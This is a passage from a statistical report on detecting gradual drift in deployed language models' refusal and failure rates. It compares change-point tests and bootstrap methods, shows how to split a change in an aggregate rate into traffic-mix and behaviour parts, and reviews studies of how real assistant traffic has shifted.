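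a × k/n + (k/n)^(2β) + log(n)/k.

Here *a* measures the size of any jumps in μ, and β describes how smoothly the rest of μ moves. If μ drifts at a limited speed, β is 1. Multiplying the bound by *n* gives the total, so the last term requires *k* to be much larger than √n × log(n). If μ has no jumps and β is 1, the operator can choose a window that meets this condition and grows more slowly than n^(3/4).

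If the jump has a fixed size, the conditions contradict each other. The first term, multiplied by *n*, is a × k, which is small compared with √n only if *k* is much smaller than √n, but the last term requires *k* to be much larger than √n.

An example with *n* = 10,000 independent observations, where √n is 100, illustrates the conflict. Suppose one of the averages jumps by one standard deviation of the noise. For the next *k* observations, the window still contains some data from before the jump, which adds about k/3 to the total squared error. Noise adds about n/k.

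| Window length | Error from the jump | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 100 | 133 |
| 173 | 58 | 58 | 116 |
| 400 | 133 | 25 | 158 |

Even the best window leaves a total above 100, and this minimum grows in proportion to √n, so more data doesn't solve the problem. The proposition also excludes nuisance features that wander like a random walk, because it requires β > ½.

Mies's proof requires these conditions, and breaking them does more harm to some parameters than to others. The variance of a set of scores is badly affected. Its corrected value simplifies to the squared distance between each new score and the lagged average, so a jump in the average score makes these distances too large until the window contains only scores from after the jump. Suppose the average jumps by two standard deviations halfway through 10,000 normally distributed scores with variance σ²,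 and the window length is 400. The jump creates a false bump in the cumulative sum, which raises T* to about 0.027σ². Without the jump, the 10% critical value would be about 0.017σ². The jump also raises the bootstrap critical value, but only to about 0.02σ² with short blocks, so the test would probably signal a change in variance even though the variance stayed constant.

A sudden jump in session length affects the tool-call failure rate much less. If the average session grows from 10 calls to 20 and the failure rate stays at 5%, a window with both old and new sessions still has a failure rate of about 5%. The outdated estimate of session length changes the weight given to each session, but it doesn't push the corrected values consistently up or down. Mies's conditions don't cover this case, but the jump should have little effect.

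The problem doesn't arise for a plain refusal rate, because the window estimate cancels out of the cumulative sum. The test remains valid even if the noise variance jumps.

An operator who knows when a jump happened, for example from a deployment log, could restart the window on that date. Estimates from the new window are noisy at first, but in the example above this noise adds only about 7 to the total squared error, compared with 133 from a 400-observation window that includes the jump. For a jump on an unknown date, Mies suggests that a better way of tracking μ might meet the conditions, but leaves developing one to future work.

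Dette and colleagues offer a partial solution for correlations, a test that allows the variance to jump once, on an unknown date. The test estimates the date by comparing squared errors in neighbouring stretches of data, then smooths the variance separately on each side. The average must still change smoothly, and their theory doesn't cover a second jump in the variance.

### Earlier and later tests

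Mies's bootstrap follows one by Zhou (2013), in *Heteroscedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Structural Change Detection*. Zhou argued that conventional tests confuse changes in the mean with changes in variance and dependence, because they assume that a series with a constant mean is stationary. Zhou's bootstrap provides critical values that remain valid when the variance and dependence change, whether smoothly or suddenly. But Zhou's test is for changes in the mean. In the tool-call example, it could be applied to failed calls per session and total calls per session, and it would correctly detect a change in both.

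Vogt and Dette (2015), in *Detecting gradual changes in locally stationary processes*, use a different method to estimate when a gradual change began. They assume that a feature is constant up to some date and then starts to vary. For each date, they use a form of CUSUM to compute how much the feature has varied so far. This quantity is zero until the change begins and positive afterwards, so they estimate the start as the point where it rises clearly above zero. The operator can set the chance of placing the start too early. Changes that start more slowly and smoothly are harder to date.

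An estimated start date would help an engineer searching a deployment log, because the last day a CUSUM monitor was at zero can be about a week after a slow rise began. Vogt and Dette's method covers means, variances, covariances and other features that can be computed from a set of averages. However, it reacts to a change in any of those averages, so in the tool-call example it would detect the growth in session length even though the failure rate was constant.

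Other researchers have tried to avoid estimating the noise level by dividing the test statistic by a second statistic, computed from the same data, that grows with the noise in the same way. If the noise doubles, both statistics double and their ratio stays the same. This method is called self-normalisation, and in its basic form it requires the noise level to be constant over time.

Pešta and Wendler combined self-normalisation with a simpler bootstrap that multiplies single observations by random numbers instead of using blocks. This bootstrap doesn't reproduce the dependence between observations, but the self-normalised ratio cancels the effect of that dependence, provided that its pattern stays constant. Their method doesn't require choosing a window, lag or block length. It tests for a single sudden change in the mean.

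*Self-Normalization for CUSUM-based Change Detection in Locally Stationary Time Series* (Heinrichs, 2025) extends self-normalisation to series whose variance and dependence change smoothly. The method divides the record into short blocks and reorders the observations. With 1,000 observations and blocks of ten, it takes the first observation from each of the 100 blocks, then the second from each, and so on. Each pass covers the whole record, so a slow change in the mean has little effect on the cumulative sum of the reordered series, while the total noise is the same as in the original. Dividing the CUSUM statistic of the original series by that of the reordered series therefore cancels the noise level. Heinrichs proves that, given enough data, the test detects gradual, sudden and multiple changes, but only in the mean.

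Heinrichs's test has low power in shorter records. *Self-normalised change point tests that remain pivotal under non-stationarity* (Heinrichs and Mies, 2026) compares several methods at a nominal 5% level. Heinrichs's test gave false alarms in at most 0.8% of simulated records. But with 500 independent observations and constant noise, it detected a step of two standard deviations only 48% of the time, whereas Zhou's bootstrap test always detected it.

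In the same simulations, Zhou's bootstrap test gave false alarms in 21% to 29% of records when the noise was extremely uneven, with half of its total variance in roughly the last 3% of the record. Increasing the number of observations from 100 to 500 helped little. Mies's test for a smooth function of averages uses a similar bootstrap, so it could have the same problem if, for example, a record ends during a chaotic product launch.

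Heinrichs and Mies also proposed a new self-normalised test, but it counts jumps in the mean. It compares how well a few constant levels fit the data with how well more levels fit. A limited number of levels can't fit a slope exactly, and Heinrichs and Mies state that the test is inconsistent for smooth changes, so more data won't necessarily bring its power close to 100%. The test also needs reasonably long records. With 100 observations and very uneven noise, it gave false alarms at least 78% of the time.

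Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series*, likewise assume that the mean moves only in jumps. Their method tests the whole record, splits it at the most likely jump and then tests each part. It divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the parts in proportion to their length. The model allows the noise to change in almost any way, but it does not cover a gradual rise in the mean.

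Bootstrap tests can also handle a whole curve for each day, such as the success rate at each conversation length. *A Functional Central Limit Theorem for Locally Stationary Time Series* (Heinrichs and Rodríguez, 2026) proves that a block multiplier bootstrap works for such data. In the paper's simulations, a test using the largest gap between curves detected changes confined to a small part of the curve, while a test using the average squared gap mostly missed them. These too are tests of the mean, here the average curve.

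| Method | What it examines | Changes covered | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Mean | Gradual or sudden | Variance and dependence |
| Vogt and Dette | Start of a change in a mean, variance or similar feature | Gradual or sudden | Only features other than the averages that define it |
| Dette and colleagues | Autocorrelation | Gradual or sudden | Mean, smoothly; variance, with at most one jump |
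| Mies | Any smooth function of averages | Gradual or sudden | The averages themselves, smoothly; variance and dependence |
| Pešta and Wendler | Mean | One sudden change | Variance |
| Heinrichs | Mean | Gradual or sudden | Variance and dependence, smoothly |
| Heinrichs and Mies | Number of jumps in the mean | Sudden | Variance and dependence |
| Cai and Zhou | Number and dates of jumps in the mean | Sudden | Variance and dependence |

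An operator looking for gradual drift in an aggregate refusal rate, which is a mean, could use Zhou's test or, with a long record, Heinrichs's. A failure rate per tool call or a refusal rate within a slice is a ratio of averages, so the operator needs a test that allows those averages to drift. Mies's is the only test in the table that does so for ratios.

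## Which tests detect gradual drift better

The case for gradual-change tests depends on four claims: slow drift is common, monitors built for sudden changes have less power to detect it, tests designed for gradual trends recover that power, and they keep this advantage when data arrive day by day. Documented incidents only partly support the first claim, and the power gained by using these tests is modest.

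### How common slow drift is

Chen and Hong (2012) argue in *Testing for Smooth Structural Changes in Time Series Models via Nonparametric Regression* that sudden breaks are unusual in economies, because new technology, changing preferences and new policies usually take time to have an effect.

An operator can replace a deployed language model's system prompt for every user within minutes, and most of the causes documented in the incidents above were sudden. Gradual drift was more plausible in the aggregate rate than within a single slice of traffic.

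One record can also contain both kinds of change. Ng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series*, distinguish a jump, where a parameter's level changes suddenly, from a kink, where only its slope changes suddenly. A refusal rate that starts to climb after months of stability has a kink. They say earlier research on series that also change smoothly looked only for jumps.

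### What a slope costs a break test

The retrospective CUSUM statistic, T(u) = M(u) − u × M(1), measures how far the running total M(u) deviates from a straight line. Suppose a rate rises by *d* in total, with everything measured from the rate's starting level.

If the rate jumps by d halfway through, M(½) is 0 and M(1) is d/2, so T(½) is −d/4. If it rises evenly by d from start to finish, M(½) is d/8 and M(1) is d/2, so T(½) is −d/8. The even rise therefore gives half the signal of the jump. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the CUSUM needs about four times as much data to detect the even rise as to detect the jump.

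Most of this penalty comes from the slope itself. A rate that jumps by d halfway through the year is always d/2 from its average for the year, while a rate that rises evenly by d spends much of the year close to its average. The mean squared distance from the average is d²/4 for the step and d²/12 for the slope. Even a test given the exact shape in advance would need three times as much data to detect the slope as to detect the step.

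A test loses efficiency when it looks for the wrong shape of change. Suppose behaviour drifts linearly by a total of d over the record, and an operator compares the average in the second half with the average in the first. The averages differ by d/2, and the standard error of the difference is 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one observation and *n* is the number of observations. The squared ratio of signal to noise is then nd²/(16σ²). For the best linear-trend test it is nd²/(12σ²), so the before-and-after comparison has 12/16, or 75%, of the trend test's efficiency.

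If the rate jumps at the midpoint, the trend test has 75% of the efficiency of the before-and-after comparison, the same loss as in the opposite case. This is because the efficiency equals the squared correlation between the shape the test is designed to detect and the shape of the actual change.

The table shows how many graded responses each test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 3.0% to 3.5%. The numbers are for independent responses and a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%.

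| Shape of the rise | Before-and-after comparison | Linear-trend test |
|---|---|---|
| Step at the midpoint | 31,000 | 41,000 |
| Even slope over the whole record | 124,000 | 93,000 |

At 1,000 graded responses a day, the right test for a slope needs about three months of data, compared with about four for a before-and-after comparison. With 93,000 responses, the before-and-after comparison would still detect the slope 69% of the time.

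The date of a change can matter more than its shape. If a step comes 90% of the way through the record, a trend test, which fits a straight line to the whole record, has only 27% of the efficiency of a break test, which compares the data before and after a chosen date, split at the right date. A break test split at the midpoint has 11%. If the rate stays level for half the record and then climbs evenly, a break test split about 68% of the way through has 84% of the best possible efficiency, slightly more than the trend test's 80%. An operator who doesn't know the date has to search for it, which raises the break test's critical value.

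### Near-equivalence across many kinds of change

Elliott and Müller (2006), in *Efficient Tests for General Persistent Time Variation in Regression Coefficients*, reached a similar conclusion for a much wider range of changes, including a few large breaks, many small ones, clusters of breaks and smooth transitions to a new level. A statistician could design an optimal test for any one of these, but Elliott and Müller prove that, in large samples, knowing exactly which process produced the changes does not make the test more powerful. The average size of the changes determines these tests' power.

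Their working paper, *Optimally Testing General Breaking Processes in Linear Time Series Models* (2004), also compares their test with four established ones. For changes within the class, the established tests needed roughly 15% to 30% more data to match its power. For a single break, tests designed for that case did only slightly better than theirs.

The theorem assumes that changes in the parameter average zero, so it doesn't cover a steady trend in one direction, such as a refusal rate that climbs by 0.05 points every week. The efficiency calculation above does cover that case and gives a similar result, with the mismatched test needing a third more data.

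If tests for different shapes behave so similarly, a rejection is weak evidence about the shape. Elliott and Müller warn that a rejection from a single-break test doesn't imply that there was a single break. In the refusal example, a step at the midpoint reproduces 75% of the slope's signal, which leaves 25% to tell the two apart. Distinguishing the slope from that step therefore takes about four times as much data as detecting the slope, or roughly 370,000 responses instead of 93,000.

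Methods that fit only steps can also mistake gradual change for a series of abrupt breaks. Ng and colleagues describe an earthquake dataset in which such a model found far too many breaks, while a model that allowed smooth change between breaks fitted much better. An engineer who applied a step-only method to a slow rise in refusals might search the deployment log for several events that never happened.

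Ng and colleagues' method estimates the number, dates and types of breaks while allowing smooth change between them. However, it detects changes in the variance of readings and in their dependence on earlier readings, and assumes that their average stays at zero, so an operator could not use it directly to find a change in an average refusal rate.

### Comparing a smoothed curve with a constant

Chen and Hong designed a test that needs no assumption about the shape of the change. It fits the record twice, once with constant coefficients and once with coefficients that follow a smooth curve, and averages the squared difference between the two sets of fitted values. A large average is evidence that the coefficients changed. To find the critical value, the analyst builds artificial records from the constant fit, adding noise based on the residuals from the smooth fit.

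Applied to a year of daily refusal rates, the simple rule for choosing the amount of smoothing would estimate each day's level from about 32 days on either side. This averages out much of the daily noise but also blurs short faults.

The simulations used a regression in which an outcome depends on one input, and the coefficients either stayed constant or changed. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulated records, each with 250 observations, in which each test detected the change. Each test's critical value was set to give 5% false alarms, so the percentages measure power alone.

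| Test | One lasting break | Temporary break | Smooth fall and return | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed curve (Chen and Hong) | 86% | 75% | 88% | 98% |
| One break at an unknown date (Andrews) | 89% | 33% | 60% | 95% |
| Up to five breaks (Bai and Perron) | 87% | 63% | 68% | 79% |
| General persistent change (Elliott and Müller) | 87% | 71% | 89% | 98% |
| Linear trend (Lin and Teräsvirta) | 81% | 6% | 6% | 89% |

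The smoothed-curve test does nearly as well as the single-break test even on a single break, and much better on the other patterns except the random walk. In the fall-and-return pattern, the coefficients fall smoothly until the middle of the record and then return to their starting values, unlike the one-way slope that most concerns someone monitoring drift. A single-break test struggles with this pattern because the averages before and after the midpoint are the same. The linear-trend test also fails because the fall and rise cancel out.

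The 28-point advantage of Chen and Hong's test over the single-break test is therefore weak evidence that it would better detect a refusal rate that only climbs. Chen and Hong acknowledge that break tests can have more power than theirs against smooth changes in large samples. As the sample size n grows, the smallest smooth change a break test can detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5), compared with n^(−0.45) for their test with the usual amount of smoothing. With a hundred times as much data, the break test could detect a change one-tenth as large as before, and their test could detect one about one-eighth as large.

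Elliott and Müller's test, which needs no smoothing, detected the fall and return about as well as the smoothed-curve test. The smoothed-curve test's advantage over the single-break test shrank as the records got longer. With 100 observations, the smoothed-curve test detected the fall and return 44% of the time and the single-break test 22%. With 500, the rates were almost 100% and 94%.

Chen and Hong also applied three of the tests to real data, checking whether the relationships between 14 financial and economic variables and monthly US stock returns were stable. For 1947 to 2005, all three tests rejected stability for all 14 variables at the 5% level. For 1976 to 2005, at the 10% level, the smoothed-curve test rejected it for 13 variables, Bai and Perron's for 12 and Elliott and Müller's for 11. We can't rank the tests by these counts because nobody knows which relationships changed. Chen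 and Hong note that a badly specified regression could also cause rejections.

### Large changes that inflate the noise estimate

A test can become less likely to detect a change as the change grows. Perron and Yamamoto (2012), in *On the Usefulness or Lack Thereof of Optimality Criteria for Structural Change Tests*, show this for Elliott and Müller's test. Their clearest example is the US real interest rate from 1961 to 1986, whose average shifted by more than 7 percentage points in 1980. Elliott and Müller's test rejects stability at the 5% level when its statistic is below −8.36, but here the statistic was −6.51, which is not significant even at the 10% level. The sup-Wald test, which tests for a single break, gave a statistic of 74.50, far above its rejection threshold of 8.85.

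The two tests handle large shifts differently because of how they estimate noise. Elliott and Müller's test fits one constant level and treats all movement around it as noise. After a large shift, the readings stay far above or below that level for long periods, which looks like strong correlation between neighbouring readings. The correction for correlation then raises the noise estimate so much that the shift no longer stands out. The sup-Wald test estimates noise after allowing for a break, so most of the shift doesn't enter the estimate.

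In Perron and Yamamoto's simulations, the two tests performed almost equally well without a correction for correlation. With the correction, the power of Elliott and Müller's test rose and then fell, sometimes to zero, as the changes grew. This happened both with single breaks and when the coefficient followed a random walk, which is the more gradual case.

A retrospective CUSUM with the same kind of noise estimate can also miss a steady drift. The estimate depends on how many days of correlation it allows for, which Perron and Yamamoto set with an automatic rule. For a year of daily refusal rates, each from 1,000 responses, the rule gives about 11 days if refusals rise evenly from 5% to 8%. The test detects this drift, with a statistic of about 2.4 against a 5% critical value of 1.36. If refusals rise evenly from 5% to 20%, the rule gives about 51 days, and the test misses the larger drift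 because the statistic falls to about 1.2.

An operator would notice a rise to 20% on a chart, but might miss the same fault in an automated system that watches hundreds of rates. The remedy is to estimate noise around a fitted curve or break, or from a stable reference period. Chen and Hong's bootstrap does this with residuals around the smooth curve, and Mies's with local averages.

### Detection delay in a live stream

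For an operator who wants an early alarm, a test's power on a complete record matters less than how many days sooner a live monitor would detect drift if it were designed for gradual change.

Suppose a rate starts to rise by β standard errors a day, and a monitor measures evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A monitor that knows the slope exactly gathers, on average, evidence of about

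β²t³/6

by day *t*. A CUSUM expects a step. If the operator tunes it to a step of two-thirds of the rise reached by day *t*, the evidence is

4β²t³/27,

which is eight-ninths as much. Because evidence grows with the cube of time, the CUSUM needs only about 4% longer to reach the same threshold. If the slope-aware monitor raises an alarm after 50 days, the CUSUM does so after about 52.

The earlier 60-day example gives a similar result. Ignoring noise, an e-detector tuned to a step rise of one percentage point gave an alarm on day 20. Retuning it to 0.69 points, one standard error of a day's rate, brings the alarm forward two days, to day 18. An e-detector given the exact slope, with the same threshold, gives an alarm one day earlier still, on day 17.

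Another common monitor is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. Each day it combines the new reading with the previous average:

Z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)Z_(t−1),

where x_t is the new reading and λ is its weight. An alarm sounds when Z_t moves too far from the reference level. With λ = 0.1 and about the same average run length as the CUSUM, it would give an alarm on day 17 of the 60-day rise, again ignoring noise, compared with day 19 for the CUSUM. The EWMA contains no model of a slope. It does well here because it averages over roughly the period in which the rise becomes visible.

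In Zou, Liu and Wang's calculations, halving the CUSUM's allowance shortened the delay in detecting a very slow rise by 12%. Designing the test for a step instead of a slope had a smaller effect, lengthening the delay by 4%.

These comparisons all use a fixed reference. A short rolling reference makes slow drift far harder to detect than any mismatch between the shape of the drift and the shape the test is designed for, so an operator whose break monitor misses slow drift should check the reference before replacing the monitor.

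Repeating a retrospective test on recent data is a poor substitute for a live monitor. With the noise level known, a retrospective CUSUM run every day on the latest 365 days would not detect the 60-day rise at the 5% critical value until about day 28, and the daily repetition would add false alarms.

No one has measured the size of any gain on live language-model traffic. These calculations assume independent readings and a steady rise, and real traffic might favour one method more strongly. Even so, they make it unlikely that changing the form of the test alone would bring a large improvement.

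### Choosing a method for the task

A CUSUM with a low allowance or an EWMA with a low weight, each with a fixed reference, is a sensible choice for early warning of slow drift. The operator should tune it to the smallest lasting change that would justify an investigation. Slope-aware monitors are harder to set up and offer little benefit unless the operator has a good idea of how fast the rate will rise.

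A short fault needs a different method. Suppose refusals jump from 5% to 8% for three days and then return to normal. The Shewhart chart with a limit of 7.12% has about an 85% chance of raising an alarm on the first day, and the CUSUM tuned to one standard error would usually raise one on the second. But if the fault came in the middle of a 90-day record, the retrospective CUSUM statistic would reach only about 0.7, roughly half the critical value, because the 87 normal days would dilute the three bad ones.

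A retrospective audit can use the whole record, and the operator often doesn't know what shape of drift to expect. Chen and Hong's simulations support using tests that cover many shapes in this case, such as their smoothed-curve test or Elliott and Müller's, provided the noise estimate is sound. These tests can detect a decline that an engineer later reversed, which a linear-trend test could miss entirely. For a ratio such as failed tool calls per call, Mies's test is more suitable.

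For an audit aimed specifically at detecting a long one-way slope, a linear-trend test is the natural choice. Comparing the first third of the record with the last third, ignoring the middle, is simpler. On an even slope, this comparison is 89% as efficient as the trend test, while comparing two halves is 75% as efficient. However, comparing thirds has less power to detect a step at the midpoint, where its efficiency is 67%, compared with 100% for halves.

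### Power and false rejections

A test that rejects more often is better only if it doesn't also reject more often when nothing has changed. Chen and Hong checked this with records of 500 observations in which the coefficients stayed constant but the amount of noise depended on the input. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. The versions of the tests that assumed constant noise gave these results with large-sample critical values:

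| Test | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Elliott and Müller | 51% |
| Smoothed curve (Chen and Hong) | 47% |
| Up to five breaks (Bai and Perron) | 43% |
| One break (Andrews) | 33% |

Ranking these tests only by how often they reject would put the ones with the most false alarms first. Versions that allowed for changing noise reduced the false alarm rate to 5% for Elliott and Müller's test and 7% for the smoothed-curve test. Keeping the original smoothed-curve statistic but using a bootstrap critical value reduced that test's rate from 47% to 8%.

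The bootstrap therefore helps mainly by giving more reliable critical values. Kapetanios's *Bootstrap-based tests for deterministic time-varying coefficients in regression models* (2008) likewise proposes it because tests for smooth change reject too often with large-sample critical values. In Chen and Hong's simulations, tests using bootstrap critical values mostly had about the same power as tests using critical values set to give exactly 5% false alarms.

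A bootstrap can also give the wrong critical value. Zhou (2014), in *Nonparametric specification for non-stationary time series regression*, studied a test that compares how well constant and smoothly changing coefficients fit the data. Zhou showed that the usual bootstrap, which treats residuals as independent, can fail when neighbouring observations are correlated, even if the data are stationary. Zhou proposed a bootstrap that remains valid in such cases and proved that the test can still detect small changes at the best possible rate.

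Chen and Hong's test assumes that earlier data can't predict the current error, and its bootstrap generates each day's noise independently. Daily refusal rates could easily break that assumption, for example if one unusual news story affects requests for a week. An operator should check for correlation between days before relying on the critical value.

Even a perfectly calibrated test of the aggregate refusal rate can detect changes in traffic as well as changes in the model. If a growing share of health requests raised the rate evenly from 3.0% to 3.5%, the linear-trend test would again reject the null hypothesis of no change more often than the before-and-after comparison. Those rejections would be correct, because the rate did rise. But an operator who took them as evidence that the model had become stricter would be wrong more often with the more powerful test.

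## When a traffic shift can be told from a change in the model

An operator who detects a rise in the aggregate refusal rate can try to work out how much of it came from the traffic mix and how much from the system. Demographers face the same problem, since a country's death rate can rise as its population ages even if people of every age are healthier than before. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two such rates into a part due to the population's makeup and a part due to the rates within each group, and it works equally well for refusals.

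### Splitting a change in the aggregate

Let w_k and b_k be the traffic share and behaviour measure of slice *k* in the reference period, and w′_k and b′_k their current values. The change in the aggregate rate is then

R′ − R = Σ (w′_k − w_k) b_k + Σ w_k (b′_k − b_k) + Σ (w′_k − w_k)(b′_k − b_k).

The first sum, the mix part, is how much the overall rate would have changed if only the traffic had shifted. The second, the behaviour part, is how much it would have changed if only the system had. The third is the interaction, which is positive when the rate rises most in the slices that are growing. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) similarly notes that prediction models' errors can grow non-linearly when the inputs and their relationship to the outcome shift together.

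Suppose an assistant receives only coding and health requests, and the operator compares three quarters of a year.

| Quarter | Coding share | Health share | Coding refusals | Health refusals | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Third | 64% | 36% | 1.5% | 7.0% | 3.48% |

Between the first and second quarters, the mix part is 0.3 × 6 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.5 points. The behaviour part and the interaction are both zero, so the whole rise comes from the change in traffic.

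Between the second and third quarters, the mix part is −0.70 points, the behaviour part is +0.75 and the interaction is −0.07. The aggregate therefore falls by only 0.02 points, even though the system has become stricter in both slices. An operator who watched only the aggregate would investigate in the second quarter, when the system had not changed, and miss the change in the third.

Analysts can also work with ratios, which are easier to read when a behaviour is rare. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) explains that the ratio of two aggregate rates equals the ratio of the standardised rates multiplied by a factor for the traffic mix. Between the second and third quarters, the standardised refusal rate rose by 21%, but the change in mix cut the aggregate rate by 18%, nearly cancelling the rise.

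### The choice of weights

Many analysts want only two parts and fold the interaction into one or both of them. In the refusal example for the third quarter, weighting the slices by the old traffic gives a behaviour part of 0.75 points, and weighting them by the new traffic gives 0.68. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) presents Kitagawa's method with the new weights, evaluating changes in death rates at the new age structure. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) keeps the interaction separate in its main analysis of job exposure to AI, and also reports a symmetric version that gives half of it to each part. For refusals, the symmetric version gives a behaviour part of 0.715 points, the same as weighting by the average of the old and new traffic. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) points out that the result is then a difference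 between two standardised rates.

The three answers are close here because the interaction is small. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) warns that different schemes can give quite different results when the interaction is large. Even the sign can change. Suppose traffic moves from 80% coding and 20% health to an even split, while refusals fall from 2% to 1% for coding and rise from 6% to 8% for health. The behaviour part is −0.4 points with the old weights and +0.5 with the new ones. The system now refuses less often on the old traffic mix but more often on the new one. A single number can't show both changes, so the operator should also report the refusal rate for each slice.

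Fixed weights from the reference period are the most practical choice for a chart that runs for months, because they make every point comparable with every other. Average weights would change with each new comparison. However, fixed weights become outdated as traffic changes, so a slice that has grown from 1% to 30% of traffic would still have a weight of 1% in the standardised rate.

### How much real traffic moves

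The mix of user requests can change substantially within a few months. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, sampled about 1,000 conversations a day with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. More complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%.

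Changes in individual users' habits contributed little to this shift. Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 people over time and found that their habits were stable, while newcomers used the product differently from earlier adopters. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals. An operator could therefore get a steadier comparison by following people who were already using the system in the reference period, although those who stay may differ from those who leave.

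Claude's traffic has shifted at a similar pace. In *Learning curves*, an Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared samples of Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Winter holidays caused some of the fall in coursework, so part of it should reverse. An increase in sign-ups also brought in more casual users.

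WildChat, a public collection of conversations that Hicke and Tomlinson also analysed, illustrates how such a shift can affect a behaviour measure. Between March 2023 and September 2024, text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3% of its conversations, while lookups fell from 32.2% to 16.6% and information gathering from 22.7% to 11.3%. Among the least active users, a model-based grader judged 94.4% of text generation tasks complete, compared with about 86% for lookups and information gathering. If those rates had stayed constant and the remaining tasks had averaged 85%, the change in mix alone would have raised the overall completion rate by about 3 percentage points.

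The largest documented traffic shift is in Codex. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that its weekly active users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. They also used a language model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners allowed training on their data.

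| Share of users who sent at least one task of this length | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These shares would rise even if people sent more requests of the same kinds. If all users drew their requests at random from one unchanging mix, sending 2.8 times as many would explain the growth in hour-long tasks, but the share of users with an eight-hour task would have reached only about 6%. This check is rough because users differ, but it suggests the requests themselves became harder.

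Harder requests can lower measured performance even when the system has not changed. In another Economic Index report, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

### What LENS measured

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) presents LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift). The study took 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, dated April 2023 to May 2024, and grouped the prompts by date, type of user and location. This gave 192 pairings of training prompts with newer or otherwise different test prompts.

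For each pairing, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned one small open model on the mismatched prompts and another, the "oracle", on prompts from the same group as the test. Both learned to imitate the answers OpenAI's models had originally given. Each model answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the shift in prompts with MAUVE, a similarity score that is lower when the shift is larger. Random samples of the same traffic scored 0.96.

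| Grouping | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The "73% average loss" in the abstract is the average of the three loss rates, not a 73% fall in performance. The result was much milder for changes over time, which matter most for monitoring drift. The model trained on older prompts won about 46% of the comparisons that had a winner.

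The size of the shift also doesn't explain the difference between the groupings. Prompts differed slightly less between types of user than between dates, yet the loss rate was twice as high. One likely reason is that both models in a date comparison trained on prompts from the same early months, so they had more in common. The training answers came from various OpenAI models, so their quality may also have differed between groups. If later users more often received answers from a better model, the oracle would have trained on better answers as well as more relevant prompts. The location groups may also differ in language, since one of the Paris prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print is in French despite their English filter.

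Hicke and Tomlinson add that WildChat overrepresents heavy users and contains many automated requests, so shifts in its traffic may not match those of an ordinary assistant. LENS is good evidence that prompts change substantially within a year. But it compares two differently trained models on the same prompts, so it gives little evidence of how far such a change would move one unchanged model's success rate.

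### Conditions for separation

Kitagawa's formula always gives an answer, but the behaviour part measures a change in the system only under three conditions:

1. The slices capture every feature of a request that both affects the behaviour and changes in frequency.
2. Each slice contains enough requests in both periods.
3. The grader applies the same standard to the same kind of response throughout.

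Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, address the same problem for prediction models. In one example, a model trained on West Virginia data to predict whether people have jobs was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They ask how much of the drop arose because Maryland has different people and how much because similar people have different chances of being employed. They note that an unrecorded factor can make the relationship between inputs and outcomes appear to change when only the mix of cases has changed. For a language model, a traffic shift that the slices don't capture will therefore be counted in the behaviour part.

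Finer slices make the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. Ten subjects, five levels of difficulty and two levels of user experience make 100 slices. A sample of 10,000 graded responses then averages only 100 per slice, and many slices will have far fewer.

### Harder questions within a slice

In the Codex study, the category for writing code includes both one-line changes and entire applications. If users move from one-line changes to entire applications, the category's share of traffic can stay constant while its success rate falls.

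*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports an experiment that monitored a small question-answering model and deliberately changed its traffic. From step 200 onwards, the model received questions that a larger model had failed to answer. The error rate rose, so the monitor's alarms were correct, but the model itself had not changed.

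Logs are not always enough to tell a traffic shift from a change in the model. Suppose the health slice contains easy and hard requests, but the logs record only that a request was about health and whether the system refused it.

| Situation | Hard share | Refusals, easy | Refusals, hard | Health refusals in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 25% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Harder questions, same system | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6% |
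| Same questions, stricter system | 25% | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| Harder questions, more lenient system | 50% | 1% | 7% | 4% |

In both the second and third rows, the logs contain 6% refusals and 94% other responses. Because the recorded data have the same distribution, no statistical test can distinguish the two situations, however many requests the operator collects. The last row is as much of a problem, because the logs show no change.

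The operator could still rule out some explanations. If a careful review of the reference period showed that the system refused 10% of hard requests, a shift towards hard requests could not by itself raise the slice's refusal rate above 10%. A rate of 12% would therefore point to a change in the system, unless users had started sending requests harder than any in the review.

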